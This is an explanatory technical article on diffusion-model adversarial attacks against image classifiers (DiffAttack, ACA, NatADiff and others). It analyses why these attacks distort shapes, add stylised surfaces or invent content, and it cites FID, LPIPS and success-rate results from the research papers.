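Pictures of animal faces would be better for finding damaged fur. In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023) attacked a classifier that sorts animal faces into cats, dogs and wildlife. Their diffusion model works on an array as large as the picture, without the 48-fold compression, so any missing fur would have to come from the diffusion process or the attack. However, the model could generate only dogs, and they published example pictures of these without quality scores or a reconstruction baseline.

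Two sets of clean face photographs had an FID of 30.67 when compared with each other. The FID was about 37 when the attack used the victim's own gradient, and between 94 and 115 when it used Inception-v3 as a surrogate. Wang and colleagues call the pictures made with the surrogate "unrealistic and dissimilar to the original image". The attack mostly changed a small area when it used the victim's gradient, but altered details over large parts of the face when it used the surrogate.

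Both versions used the same diffusion model, and both included LPIPS in the objective to keep the result close to the original. Wang and colleagues blame the damage on the surrogate, which had learned to recognise ImageNet's objects rather than individual people, so it could not direct the attack to the features that identify a face. Longer optimisation may also have caused some of the damage, since the attack needed about 43 iterations on average with the surrogate's gradient and 8 with the victim's when it edited only the latent.

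## How the object's shape becomes distorted

In some attacked pictures the object's outline changes, so that a leg bends, an ear grows, or a straight edge bulges. This distortion depends heavily on how far the attack inverts the photograph before editing it, because a diffusion model forms shapes earlier in denoising than textures. An attack can also remove texture, such as a dog's fur, without changing the outline.

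### Outlines first, details later

Noise varies about equally at every scale, from broad patches down to neighbouring pixels, but photographs vary far more at broad scales. Suppose the broad patterns in a picture have a variance of 100, the fine patterns a variance of 1, and the noise a variance of 10 at both scales. The noise hides the fine patterns but not the broad ones. As denoising lowers the noise, the network can therefore determine where a dog's body is long before it can determine where the hairs are.

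*Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters* (2023) explains this order mathematically. Its theory predicts the early part of the denoising path from only the mean and covariance of the training images, and the prediction is accurate enough to replace the early steps.

Recent generators also form coarse structure before fine detail. *Same Seed, Different Picture?* (2026) reports that the coarsest patterns vary 100 to 1,000 times as much as the finest ones when the starting noise changes. In one FLUX.1-dev example, a woman's pose and hat were already fixed when the noise weight in the latent was about 0.97, where 1 is pure noise. An orb in her hand appeared by about 0.9, and later steps only added detail.

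The same paper tested which part of the starting noise determines the composition by splitting the noise into averages over blocks of 2 by 2 positions and the fine remainder. After replacing only the fine remainder, the early estimates of the picture still closely resembled the original run, with a cosine similarity of 0.86 to 0.98 across four models. Replacing the block averages instead reduced the similarity to within 0.04 of zero, and the composition was lost.

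Much of the older theory concerned models that work directly on pixels, so it did not automatically apply to Stable Diffusion. *DreamWalk* (2024), a paper on controlling style, found the same order in Stable Diffusion by experiment. Applying a style prompt from the start changed the picture's layout, but introducing it late did not.

Diffusion models seem to set an object's shape partway through denoising, after the layout and before the texture. *Localizing Object-level Shape Variations with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) divided denoising into three intervals and changed one word of the prompt between them. The first prompt described two balls on a street, the second replaced the balls with pyramids or mugs, and the third added a word for a fluffy or metallic material. The resulting pictures showed fluffy or metallic pyramids or mugs where the balls would have been, so the first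 interval had set the layout, the second the shapes and the third the textures.

An attack that edits only a nearly clean latent should therefore affect mostly surfaces, while the same attack on a noisier latent can also affect shapes. For example, if the edit adds a faint patch of brown beside a dog's ear with many denoising steps left, the network may turn the patch into part of the ear, producing a wider ear with a clean edge and fur. The result can look natural even though the ear is the wrong shape.

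### Inversion depth

DiffAttack inverts 5 of its 20 steps, a quarter of the path to pure noise. On Stable Diffusion's standard noise schedule, the latent at that point is roughly

$$z_t \approx 0.82\,z_0 + 0.57\,\epsilon$$

and halfway along the path it is roughly

$$z_t \approx 0.53\,z_0 + 0.85\,\epsilon$$

So the picture outweighs the noise at a quarter of the path, and the noise outweighs the picture at half.

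Chen and colleagues tested both depths, then added their two other controls one at a time: a penalty based on self-attention, explained below, and null-text inversion, which repairs the initial reconstruction.

| Steps inverted, out of 20 | Self-attention control | Reconstruction repair | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | No | 97.9 |
| 5 | No | No | 66.7 |
| 5 | Yes | No | 63.5 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | 62.3 |
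| Clean photographs | – | – | 57.8 |

The deep version scores 40.1 points worse than clean photographs. Halving the depth removes 31.2 of those points, the self-attention control removes another 3.2, and the repair removes 1.2. The order of the tests partly explains this ranking, because the self-attention control was tested only on the shallow version, which had less damage left to remove. It might have removed more from the deep version, at 10 steps.

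FID also doesn't separate distorted shape, such as a bent leg, from lost detail, such as missing fur. The evidence that inversion depth affects shape in particular comes from example images, where Chen and colleagues saw that a shallower inversion did much to preserve the structure.

Another of their tests supports this. They kept 5 inverted steps but divided the whole path into 10 steps instead of 20, so the inversion again reached the halfway point. They left the results out of their graph because the quality was poor and the structure "completely changed". The damage evidently depends on how noisy the latent becomes, which can't be judged from the number of inverted steps without knowing the total number of steps.

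These results are a little surprising, because an undisturbed model usually sets the overall shape before the halfway point of denoising. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 50 denoising steps and found that the cross-attention maps already showed the object's shape with about 40 steps left. DiffAttack's deep version starts denoising at the equivalent of 25 steps left.

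The attack probably disturbs a shape that the latent already contains. The noisy latent retains the image's broad patterns, so the optimiser can alter them, and the remaining steps then produce an image that follows the altered patterns. The exact noise levels may differ for DiffAttack, which runs Stable Diffusion on unusually small pictures.

### What the attack gains from depth

Inverting the image for only one or two steps would avoid most of this distortion, but it would also limit how much the attack can change the image. A small edit to a nearly clean latent changes the picture only slightly, whereas the network can turn a small edit to a noisy latent into a different edge or limb.

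They also tested how much the attack's structure controls, which include the limit on depth, weaken it. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, removing these controls lowered the other classifiers' average accuracy from 38.2% to 25.5% but raised the FID from 63.9 to 96.2.

Removing the controls did not strengthen the attack on VGG-19 itself, whose accuracy was 2.7% with them and 3.9% without them. It only made the attack transfer better to other classifiers, perhaps because a badly distorted object is harder for any classifier to recognise. If people can't recognise the object either, the picture is no longer an adversarial example.

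A shallow edit can still be strong if it is large enough. The Latent Transfer Attack of Shaar and colleagues, for example, is strong without inverting any steps. DiffAttack makes only modest edits to the latent, so it relies more on the denoising steps to enlarge their effect. Deeper edits and larger edits can both strengthen an attack, but both can also damage the picture.

More recent attacks have gone somewhat deeper by adding other constraints. *IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) edits the latent at step 20 of 50, or 40% of the path. Pan, Chen and colleagues chose this depth by limiting the LPIPS distance from the original photograph to 0.14. Step 20 gave a distance of 0.13, step 24 exceeded the limit, and shallower edits transferred less well. Their objective also penalises LPIPS directly, so the result does not show that DiffAttack could safely use the same depth.

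Pan and colleagues also tested ACA, which edits the latent at the noisy end of the path. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ACA's LPIPS was 0.378, compared with 0.137 for DiffAttack. ACA fooled other classifiers 60.5% of the time and DiffAttack 60.9%. The attacks differ in more than how far along the path they edit the latent, but ACA's much larger changes did not give it a higher success rate here.

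Memory is another reason to keep the inversion shallow. An ordinary attack has to store the intermediate results of every denoising step to compute the gradient, so memory use grows roughly in proportion to the inversion's depth. DiffAttack needs about 14 gigabytes for one small picture, compared with 0.3 for a simple pixel attack. Pan and colleagues cut their attack's peak memory use from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes by recalculating the intermediate results instead of storing them. Some early attacks may therefore have avoided the worst distortion partly because their hardware lacked the memory for a deeper inversion.

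### Self-attention as a record of layout

The optimiser can still move edges after a shallow inversion, so DiffAttack penalises changes in layout. The penalty uses the network's self-attention layers, where each position in the latent draws information from other positions in the latent rather than from the prompt.

In a self-attention layer, every position produces a query and a key, which are both lists of $d$ numbers. The layer compares each query with every key and turns the results into weights:

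$$S = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Row $i$ of the map $S$ shows how much position $i$ draws from each position, and the weights in a row add up to 1. Positions that resemble each other tend to have high weights. In a picture of a dog on grass, a position on the dog's back might draw heavily on the rest of the coat and very little on the grass. The map therefore roughly records the dog's outline but not its colour.

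DiffAttack keeps an unedited copy of the inverted latent and denoises it alongside the edited one. At every denoising step it compares the two maps and penalises the difference:

$$\min_{z_t}\;\bigl\| S_t - S_{t(\mathrm{fix})} \bigr\|_2^2$$

If the dog's ear spreads into the grass, positions that resembled grass begin to resemble the coat. This changes their rows of the map and raises the penalty.

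The penalty compares how parts of the image resemble each other, so the attack can alter a surface without raising the penalty much if the whole surface changes in the same way. A brown coat, for example, could become smoother or darker while its parts still resembled each other and differed from the grass. The map also marks a boundary only weakly where the object and background look alike, as with a white dog in snow.

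The map's resolution is also limited, since each latent position covers 8 by 8 pixels and the deeper layers of the network use coarser grids. An edge can therefore move a few pixels without changing which positions lie on the dog. Small parts are also vulnerable because they cover few positions. A paw may cover only a handful, so even a badly bent paw adds little to a sum over the whole map.

The penalty's reference is itself a reconstruction, so if encoding and inversion have already shifted an edge, the penalty keeps it there. The penalty is also only one term in the objective, so optimisation can still change the layout somewhat if that raises the surrogate's loss enough.

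Chen and colleagues acknowledge that DiffAttack still distorts some pictures a lot, and they reduce the inversion depth for those pictures. The self-attention control therefore doesn't remove the need for a shallow inversion in these cases, and someone has to notice the distortion before reducing the depth.

### A lorikeet with the wrong prompt

The prompt can also distort an object's shape if it names the wrong object while the model is still forming the outline. *ObjectAdv* (Zhao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a photograph of a lorikeet, a small, brightly coloured parrot. The method divides denoising into an early stage, meant to restore the original's layout and shape, and a late stage, in which the attack runs.

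When the prompt called a lorikeet a cockatoo, a different kind of parrot, throughout the early stage, the bird came out deformed. Calling it a lorikeet gave a better picture, but the attack no longer fooled the classifier. Zhao and colleagues then used the correct name early and a wrong one late, which kept the bird's outline and still fooled the classifier.

This is what we would expect from the experiment with balls, pyramids and mugs. A wrong name can change the outline in the early stage, but mostly changes surface detail in the late stage. However, this is a single example with no measurement of the bird's shape. Its setup is also unclear, because the published settings list five inverted steps in total and place the attack in the last five, so there would be no early stage.

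Measurements of late wrong-class guidance come from Chen, Cheng and colleagues, whose attack uses the victim's output probabilities. One version finds the victim's most probable wrong label at each step and adds guidance towards that class:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + w\,(\epsilon_{\mathrm{orig}} - \epsilon_\varnothing) + s\,(\epsilon_{\mathrm{wrong}} - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

The three predictions use the empty prompt, the original class and the wrong class, and $s$ sets the strength of the wrong-class prediction. The guidance acts only in the last 5 of 20 steps.

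This guidance, a late prompt for the wrong class, seems fairly harmless by itself. With $s = 1.5$ and no other edit to the latent, ResNet-50 still labelled 85.2% of the pictures correctly, and the FID was 59.5, close to the 57.8 of clean photographs.

It did more damage when combined with the main attack, raising the FID from 59.9 to 63.2. Across all six variants of the attack, it raised the FID by 2.1 to 4.5 points at $s = 1.5$ and by 5.4 to 9.3 points at $s = 2.5$. Chen, Cheng and colleagues warn that strong guidance can bring in features of the wrong class. The scores do not separate the effect of changed outlines from that of new markings or colours.

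### Drift after the edit

Distortion can also build up after the edit. *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) argues that attacks such as DiffAttack and ACA perturb the latent once and then denoise it without correction, so small errors from the perturbation accumulate over the remaining steps.

To see how, write $e_t$ for the difference between the edited latent and the unedited one at step $t$. If the difference is small, one DDIM step changes it to approximately

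$$e_{t-1} \approx \left(a_t I + b_t \frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta}{\partial z_t}\right) e_t, \qquad a_t = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_{t-1}}{\alpha_t}}$$

Because $I$ leaves the difference unchanged and $a_t$ is slightly greater than 1, the first term enlarges the difference a little. In the second term, $b_t$ is a negative number set by the noise schedule, and the term removes whatever part of the difference the network predicts to be noise.

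If the network treated none of the edit as noise, the difference would grow by a factor of $1/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ by the end of denoising. This factor is about 1.2 for an edit made a quarter of the way to pure noise and 1.9 for one made halfway, which is one reason deeper edits do more damage. The network's response can enlarge the difference further, for example by turning a faint brown patch into part of an ear.

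The network may also predict noise less accurately when a latent differs from those it was trained on. Training latents have a predictable average and spread at each step, and an adversarial edit can shift both. The resulting prediction error makes the next latent even more unusual. According to Wang and colleagues, this cycle leads to unnatural artefacts.

They measured the drift by denoising a clean latent and an attacked one side by side. At each step they took the inner product of the two noise predictions, which is large when the predictions point the same way. For attacks that push the latent once, the predictions moved further apart as denoising went on, especially at the last step. Their own attack, which edits the latent at every step and then corrects its average and spread, kept the predictions much closer together. They present these results as graphs, without exact values in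 the text.

The measurement shows that the two paths separate, but not that the attacked path leaves the range of natural pictures. Any edit that changes the final picture must change some of the noise predictions, so an attack that turned a dog into a different but equally realistic dog would also score badly. The inner product is also harder to interpret because it depends on the size of the predictions as well as their direction.

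Describing DiffAttack as a single uncontrolled push is also slightly inaccurate. Its optimiser adjusts the latent according to the finished picture, so it takes the later steps into account. But its objective is based mainly on the classifier's loss and the attention maps, and has no term for whether the finished ear looks right.

Wang and colleagues' tests of their method's components suggest that repeated edits can worsen image quality unless something corrects them. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, their starting version, which edited the latent at several steps and used ordinary prompt guidance, had an FID of 69.7 (lower is better). DiffAttack, which edits a single latent, scored 62.9 in the same paper. Wang and colleagues' score also fell to 62.9 when they replaced the prompt guidance with guidance from the network's self-attention.

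They conclude that the text prompt had been making the latent drift. Depth may also have contributed, since their attack starts at step 12 of 30, or 40% of the path, while DiffAttack normally starts at 25%. A direct test of drift would keep the depth and the size of the edit constant, vary only the correction between steps, and measure how far the object's outline moves.

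## How stylised surfaces and invented content appear

An attack can introduce features that weren't in the original photograph, such as a painted-looking surface, a different sky colour or a new object. These changes differ from distortions such as a bent leg, which is still recognisable as the leg in the photograph. They happen because the denoising network turns any latent into some kind of picture, and once the attack has edited the latent, that picture may not match the original.

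### Completing an altered latent

Without an attack, the noisy latent and the tuned empty-prompt embeddings hold enough information to reconstruct the photograph. An attack changes the latent, and the network then estimates a clean picture from the changed latent and the prompt, as it was trained to do. If the change leaves a faint grey smudge in the sky behind an aircraft, the remaining steps may turn the smudge into a second plane with wings and shading, because photographs of aircraft often contain other aircraft but seldom contain smudges.

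Chen, Cheng and colleagues illustrate the pull of denoising with three clouds of points on a plane, each representing a class. They inverted a point from one cloud and pushed it towards a wrong label before each denoising step. Each step pulled the point back towards its own cloud, so an attack that estimated the victim model's gradient succeeded in only 10 of 100 runs. The pull was towards the class as a whole, not towards the starting point. In a photograph of a dog, an equivalent pull towards dogs in general could replace the dog's coat or surroundings with more typical ones.

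The completion doesn't always look natural. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) warn that a large disturbance can push a sample off the image manifold, the small set of possible pixel arrangements that look like natural pictures. The network was trained on few such latents, so its predictions become less reliable. The image may then show stray marks or a repeated pattern instead of a believable object.

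Surfaces probably look painted because denoising averages away some fine variation, while guidance strengthens whatever the model associates with the prompt. A wall could then have clear edges and strong colours but hardly any grain. This is an inference from how denoising and guidance work, since none of the attack papers discussed here measures how painted a surface looks.

### ACA step by step

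Some attacks allow such changes on purpose. In *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) designed the Adversarial Content Attack (ACA) to meet three requirements. The image should look real and the attack should go unnoticed, the attack should be free to change content such as texture and colour as long as the meaning is preserved, and the result should also fool other classifiers. They argued that earlier unrestricted attacks were weaker because they were limited to kinds of change chosen in advance, such as recolouring only regions where people rarely notice a difference.

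ACA works as follows.

1. Describe the photograph with BLIP-2, a program that writes captions, and use the caption as the prompt.
2. Encode the photograph and invert it through all 50 DDIM steps, with guidance at 1.
3. Repair the reconstruction with null-text inversion, with guidance at 7.5 and 10 adjustments per step.
4. Add a change $\delta$, which starts at zero, to the noisiest latent $z_T$. Run all 50 denoising steps and decode the result.
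5. Compute the surrogate's cross-entropy loss, minus 0.1 times the squared distance from the original.
6. Update $\delta$ so that this quantity rises, and repeat steps 4 to 6 for 10 iterations in all.

The update uses momentum, a running sum of past gradients:

$$g_k = \mu\, g_{k-1} + \frac{\nabla_{z_T}\mathcal{L}}{\|\nabla_{z_T}\mathcal{L}\|_1}, \qquad \delta_k = \Pi_\kappa\bigl(\delta_{k-1} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_k)\bigr)$$

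Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the quantity from step 5, $\mu = 1$ and $\eta = 0.04$. The operation $\Pi_\kappa$ cuts back any entry of $\delta$ that exceeds $\kappa = 0.1$. The running sum stops the direction from depending too much on a single iteration. It clearly improved transfer in Chen, Li and colleagues' tests.

Denoising can greatly enlarge an edit that stays within ACA's limit of 0.1, which is small compared with a typical number in the noisy latent, whose size is about 1. The factor of $1/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ is only about 1.2 for DiffAttack, but it reaches 14.6 at the noisy end, where ACA makes its edit. A change of 0.1 could therefore become a change of about 1.5 in the clean latent, which is larger than a typical number there. This figure is only a rough guide, because the network will remove some of the edit and reshape the rest, but it explains how such a small change can lead to a new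 scene.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues' attack fits this explanation. It uses the same limit of 0.1, and even applies it afresh at every step, but edits only the last quarter of the path. In their tests, the LPIPS distance from the original was about 0.11 for the attack's Latent-ZOsignSGD version and 0.39 for ACA.

ACA also has little control over what the new content will be. Computing the exact gradient through 50 denoising steps would take too much memory, so Chen, Li and colleagues replace the derivative of the whole process with a constant:

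$$\frac{\partial \bar z_0}{\partial z_T} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_T}} \approx 14.6$$

where $\bar z_0$ is the latent at the end of denoising. The constant then cancels in the update, which divides the gradient by its own size. In effect, ACA finds the change that would mislead the surrogate if it were made to the finished latent, and makes that change to the noise instead. The shortcut leaves out how the network responds to the edit, and that response is what turns a smudge into an aircraft.

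DiffAttack penalises changes in the self-attention maps, which record the picture's layout. ACA has no such term, only the lightly weighted squared distance. Chen, Li and colleagues list the lack of fine control over the edits as a limitation of ACA.

Most of the changes to the main object seem to come from the attack, not the inversion. Ten classifiers mislabelled an average of 7.4% of the pictures that were inverted and rebuilt without an attack, compared with 6.8% of the clean ones. This doesn't prove that the rebuilt pictures were faithful, because a classifier could miss a change of colour or a new object in the background.

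### The same picture or a different one

ACA was much stronger than earlier attacks because it was free to change an image's content. It fooled the other classifiers between 54% and 59% of the time on average, depending on which of four surrogates it used. NCF, which changes only colours and was the best earlier attack in most of these tests, averaged between 35% and 42%.

Chen, Li and colleagues argue that such changes are legitimate because the meaning survives. In one of their examples, a hot air balloon has a new texture and the sky behind it has changed colour. In another, a strawberry has a slightly different shape and colour but is still clearly a strawberry. Real photographs also vary in these ways, whereas the noise from a pixel attack doesn't resemble anything in nature. They add that defences built against pixel noise give a false sense of security, which an attack with natural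 changes can expose. Both the balloon and the strawberry would count as unrestricted examples under the 2018 definition.

ACA's first requirement, that its changes be imperceptible, is harder to meet. Someone who has the original photograph will notice that the sky has changed colour, so "imperceptible" here has to mean that the picture shows no sign of manipulation to a viewer who never sees the original. ACA does well by that standard, and its pictures even score slightly higher than clean photographs on automatic measures that don't use the original.

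However, these attacks don't always preserve the photograph's meaning. Chen, Li and colleagues show cases where the main subject changed, and suggest that the automatic captions described those photographs badly. This is plausible, because the latent at the noisy end holds only a faint trace of the photograph, so the prompt has to supply more of the content. A caption such as "a bird on a branch" would fit many species.

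The comparison pictures in Chen, Cheng and colleagues' paper contain larger changes. ACA added an aircraft and redrew the scenes around a van, a tank and a motorcyclist. It also replaced large parts of the content in a second set of twelve pictures. The aircraft looks like a successful completion of an altered latent, while APA's distorted brick wall and scribbled racetrack look more like failed completions. However, nobody has traced any of these flaws back through the denoising steps.

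These are selected examples, described by researchers presenting a rival attack, but a user study in *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025) is consistent with them. Participants' judgements of similarity to the original gave ACA a score of 0.28 and DiffAttack 0.76. Zhang and colleagues also noticed that DiffAttack's images were missing details, so participants seem to have accepted lost detail more readily than replaced content.

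The test was harder than usual because each attack had to produce one particular wrong label, drawn from 30 randomly chosen classes. ACA succeeded on the surrogate model only 6.0% of the time, against 84.2% for DiffAttack. ACA changed its images a great deal, usually without producing the intended label, which suggests that invented content need not be related to the target class.

### Guidance towards the runner-up class

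Other attacks deliberately bring in a wrong class. For example, Chen, Cheng and colleagues' attack uses what they call adaptive-target guidance, which steers the late steps towards the victim's most probable wrong label. It adds the term $s\,(\epsilon_{\mathrm{wrong}} - \epsilon_\varnothing)$ to the ordinary guidance, and the wrong label can change from step to step. If the most probable wrong label for a photograph of a husky is "wolf", the prompt for the added term is "wolf" until another wrong label becomes more probable.

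Bayes' rule explains why this term pushes towards the wrong class. The probability of a class given a latent is proportional to the probability of the latent given the class, divided by the latent's overall probability. Taking logarithms and gradients gives

$$\nabla_{z_t} \log p(y_{\mathrm{wrong}} \mid z_t) = \nabla_{z_t} \log \frac{p(z_t \mid y_{\mathrm{wrong}})}{p(z_t)} \approx -\,\frac{\epsilon_{\mathrm{wrong}} - \epsilon_\varnothing}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}$$

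The difference between the two noise predictions therefore acts like the gradient of an implicit classifier in the diffusion model. This is only approximate here because the attack has already tuned the empty prompt to reconstruct the photograph.

The diffusion model learned what wolves look like from captioned pictures, so this hidden classifier's term points towards features that people would also associate with a wolf. The victim's gradient, by contrast, can point to a pattern that changes the label but means nothing to a person.

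The size of $s$ matters because the original class has a weight of only $w = 2.5$. With $s = 1.5$, the full noise prediction is

$$\tilde\epsilon = 2.5\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{orig}} + 1.5\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{wrong}} - 3\,\epsilon_\varnothing$$

At $s = 2.5$ the husky and the wolf have equal weight, so the prompts no longer favour the animal in the photograph.

The guidance makes the attack stronger but the images worse. Chen, Cheng and colleagues tested it with six attack methods at two query budgets, and both FID and the LPIPS distance from the original rose in every case. With guidance strength $s = 1.5$, LPIPS rose by 0.019 to 0.028 and the victim models' average accuracy fell by 4.1 to 8.0 points. With $s = 2.5$, LPIPS rose by 0.043 to 0.060 and accuracy fell by 5.6 to 15.3 points.

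The table gives the results for Latent-ZOsignSGD, averaged over eleven victims. Clean photographs have an FID of 57.8.

| Guidance | Most queries per picture | Accuracy left | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 21.3% | 59.4 | 0.108 |
| Adaptive-target, $s = 1.5$ | 365 | 14.6% | 62.8 | 0.133 |
| Adaptive-target, $s = 2.5$ | 365 | 11.7% | 67.5 | 0.164 |
| Target-search | 665 | 15.4% | 60.1 | 0.111 |
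| None, double budget | 720 | 12.1% | 59.6 | 0.107 |

In the last row, doubling the number of queries made the attack almost as strong as the heaviest guidance did, with no real loss of quality. For this method, then, the wrong-class prompt mainly saves queries, and an attacker who can make more queries has little reason to accept the damage to the image.

The visible changes were modest, at least in the published examples. Chen, Cheng and colleagues saw somewhat stronger changes in fine texture with the guidance, but reported no new objects. This fits the guidance starting late, after the layout and most shapes are fixed.

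Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, also steer towards a wrong class at each step, but they take the direction from the gradient of the classifier under attack:

$$x_{\mathrm{new}} = x + s\,\sigma^2\,\nabla_x \log p(y_{\mathrm{wrong}} \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the partly denoised picture, $p$ is the classifier's probability and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise at that step. They set the strength $s$ to 0.3. Larger values made the attack more successful, but very large ones degraded the pictures, as did spreading the steering over more of the denoising steps. Strong enough steering by a classifier can therefore spoil the picture, just as naming a wrong class in the prompt can.

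### Searching close to the original prompt

Chen, Cheng and colleagues designed a second method, target-search guidance, to avoid bringing in another class. It keeps the original prompt and changes its embedding very slightly. At each step, the program tries 60 small random changes to the embedding, estimates the clean picture that each one would give, and asks the victim for its probabilities. It combines the answers into an estimated gradient $\hat g_c$ and takes a single step:

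$$c_{\mathrm{adv}} = c_{\mathrm{orig}} + \eta_c\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g_c)$$

No number in the embedding changes by more than $\eta_c$. In the example, the prompt stays very close to "husky" and never includes the word "wolf".

With the smaller query budget, the search lowered the victims' average accuracy by 5.9 to 24.6 points, while FID rose by at most 0.7 and LPIPS changed by at most 0.012. The search uses up to 61 extra queries per step, and whether they are worthwhile depends on the attack method. Latent-ZOsignSGD did better when it spent a similar number of extra queries on the latent instead, as the table shows. SimBA, which changes one number of the latent at a time, did far better with the search, leaving the victims with 55.0% accuracy, against 70.8% when the extra queries went to the latent.

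Chen, Cheng and colleagues ran a further test that comes close to isolating the effect of naming the wrong class. They blended the two kinds of guidance, shifting the weight in stages from the search to the wrong-class prompt. With ResNet-50 as the victim, FID rose steadily from 59.9 to 63.6 and LPIPS from 0.112 to 0.133, while the victim's accuracy moved between 12.6% and 14.6% with no clear trend. The wrong-class prompt therefore made the pictures worse without making the attack reliably stronger than the search did.

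### NatADiff and the two-class prompt

NatADiff goes further and deliberately uses features of the wrong class. Collins and colleagues start from ordinary photographs that classifiers get wrong, which often contain something the classifier associates with another class. For instance, a classifier that has learned to connect sharks with the sea may fail to recognise a shark lying on sand. Different classifiers tend to learn the same shortcuts from similar training pictures, so one misleading photograph can fool many of them.

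Collins and colleagues first tried steering with the classifier's gradient alone. With an ordinary classifier, this usually produces a coherent picture of the original class plus a faint perturbation, much like a pixel attack. To weaken such perturbations, they averaged the classifier's outputs over several transformed copies of the picture. That alone did not produce the kind of picture they wanted, possibly because the gradient then pushed the sample away from natural pictures altogether.

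Their solution was a second prompt that names both classes. If the true class is "burger" and the target is "banana", the second prompt is "banana and burger". In the notation used here, the noise prediction is

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + (1-\mu)\,\omega\,(\epsilon_{\mathrm{true}} - \epsilon_\varnothing) + \mu\,\rho\,(\epsilon_{\mathrm{both}} - \epsilon_\varnothing) - s\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;g$$

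where $g$ is the classifier's gradient towards the target, scaled to length 1, and $\omega$, $\rho$ and $s$ set the strengths. The number $\mu$ controls how far the picture moves towards a mixture of the classes. They start with $\mu = 0.2$, so if $\omega$ and $\rho$ are equal, a fifth of the prompt guidance comes from the two-class prompt.

The program sometimes adds noise back to the latent and repeats the denoising so that the model can correct an unnatural result. If the finished picture does not fool the classifier, the program can raise $\mu$ and $s$ and try again. The pictures that are hardest to turn into adversarial examples may therefore receive the most content from the wrong class.

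Collins and colleagues compared random targets with targets whose names a language model places close to the true class. The success rates below are averages over nine classifiers, including the surrogate.

| Surrogate | Target class | Success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Random | 56.8% | 66.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Similar | 68.2% | 51.4 |
| ViT-H | Random | 73.2% | 88.0 |
| ViT-H | Similar | 69.7% | 53.9 |

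Similar classes gave much better pictures with both surrogates. The model can draw something between two kinds of dog more easily than something between a burger and a banana, because unlikely mixtures require combinations that were rare in its training data.

The third row has the highest success rate and by far the worst FID. ViT-H is a large vision transformer that resists these attacks well, and the diffusion model had difficulty generating pictures that it would assign to a random target. Collins and colleagues found visible artefacts in these pictures, which they say "artificially inflate" the success rate. A badly damaged picture can confuse any classifier, whatever the prompt named.

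### When the wrong label becomes partly right

An adversarial example is supposed to reveal a classifier's mistake. If an image generated from the prompt "banana and burger" shows a banana beside the burger, the label "banana" is hardly a mistake. It still adds to the attack's success rate, because any label other than the intended class is scored as an error.

Zhang and colleagues explain why attacks on a single photograph tend to drift in this direction. They describe an attack as drawing a picture from the product of two probability distributions:

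$$p_{\mathrm{adv}}(x) \propto p_{\mathrm{vic}}(x)\; p_{\mathrm{dis}}(x)$$

The distribution $p_{\mathrm{vic}}$ favours pictures that the victim classifier assigns to the target class, while $p_{\mathrm{dis}}$ favours pictures close to the original. One argument is that modern robust classifiers have learned enough about each class that $p_{\mathrm{vic}}$ concentrates on pictures that resemble the target. An original photograph of something else is far from those pictures, so the two distributions hardly overlap. Few pictures therefore both fool the victim and keep their original meaning.

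Suppose each picture is a single number, and $p_{\mathrm{dis}}$ and $p_{\mathrm{vic}}$ are bell curves centred on 0 and 10, both with a standard deviation of 1. Their product peaks at 5, five standard deviations from either centre. A picture at that point would be a poor example of both classes, and diffusion models rarely produce good pictures in such unlikely regions.

The argument is weaker for ordinary classifiers, because faint noise can also fool them, so $p_{\mathrm{vic}}$ includes many pictures that look just like the original. But a diffusion-based attack passes its edit through denoising, which removes much of that noise, while visible changes are more likely to survive. The problem may be worse when the attack must transfer to other classifiers, because a real feature of the target class is more likely to fool several classifiers than a quirk of one surrogate is.

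Zhang and colleagues avoid the narrow overlap by starting from several pictures of one object, such as a particular corgi, instead of a single photograph. They generate more pictures of it in other poses and places, then train a diffusion model on the whole set. The attack may then produce any new picture of that corgi. In the numerical example, this is like widening $p_{\mathrm{dis}}$ to a standard deviation of 2. The product now peaks at 8, which is four standard deviations from the corgi's centre and two from the target's, so the picture is more plausible both as the corgi and as the target.

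A different picture is easiest to accept from this attack, because it is designed to preserve only the dog and not the whole photograph. In the paper's own tests, the attack produced the intended label on the surrogate model 97.8% of the time, and its similarity score in the user study was as high as 0.97, compared with 0.28 for ACA.

But the numerical peak has also moved closer to the target class, and the results weakly suggest the same effect. The program generates ten pictures for each corgi and target, and keeps one of those in which the victim classifier ranks the target highest. When several tie, a cautious rule keeps the one with the lowest probability for the target, and an aggressive rule keeps the one with the highest. The aggressive rule raised the success rate on one other classifier, DenseNet-161, from 3.9% to 11.5%, but lowered the pictures' similarity to the original, as judged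 by people, from 0.97 to 0.88.

The clearest case of leakage comes from Latent-HSJA, which Chen, Cheng and colleagues adapted for comparison. This attack starts with a photograph of the wrong class and moves it step by step towards the original while keeping the wrong label. After 360 queries, the pictures still contained traces of the starting photograph. After 7,200 queries, they were closer to the original, and FID improved from 67.5 to 60.9. But the attacked model's accuracy rose from 37.9% to 45.2%, partly because many pictures were so close to the boundary between the two labels that rounding their colours to save the file restored the correct label.

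Collins and colleagues could reply that ordinary photographs also mix features of several classes, and that a good classifier should cope. That is a fair defence when the misleading feature is in the background, because a classifier that labels a dog in front of the sea as a shark has made a real mistake. The defence is weaker when the attack changes the object itself, especially if the classes are similar. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, and if an attack moves a husky's face halfway towards a malamute's, "malamute" may be as good an answer as "husky".

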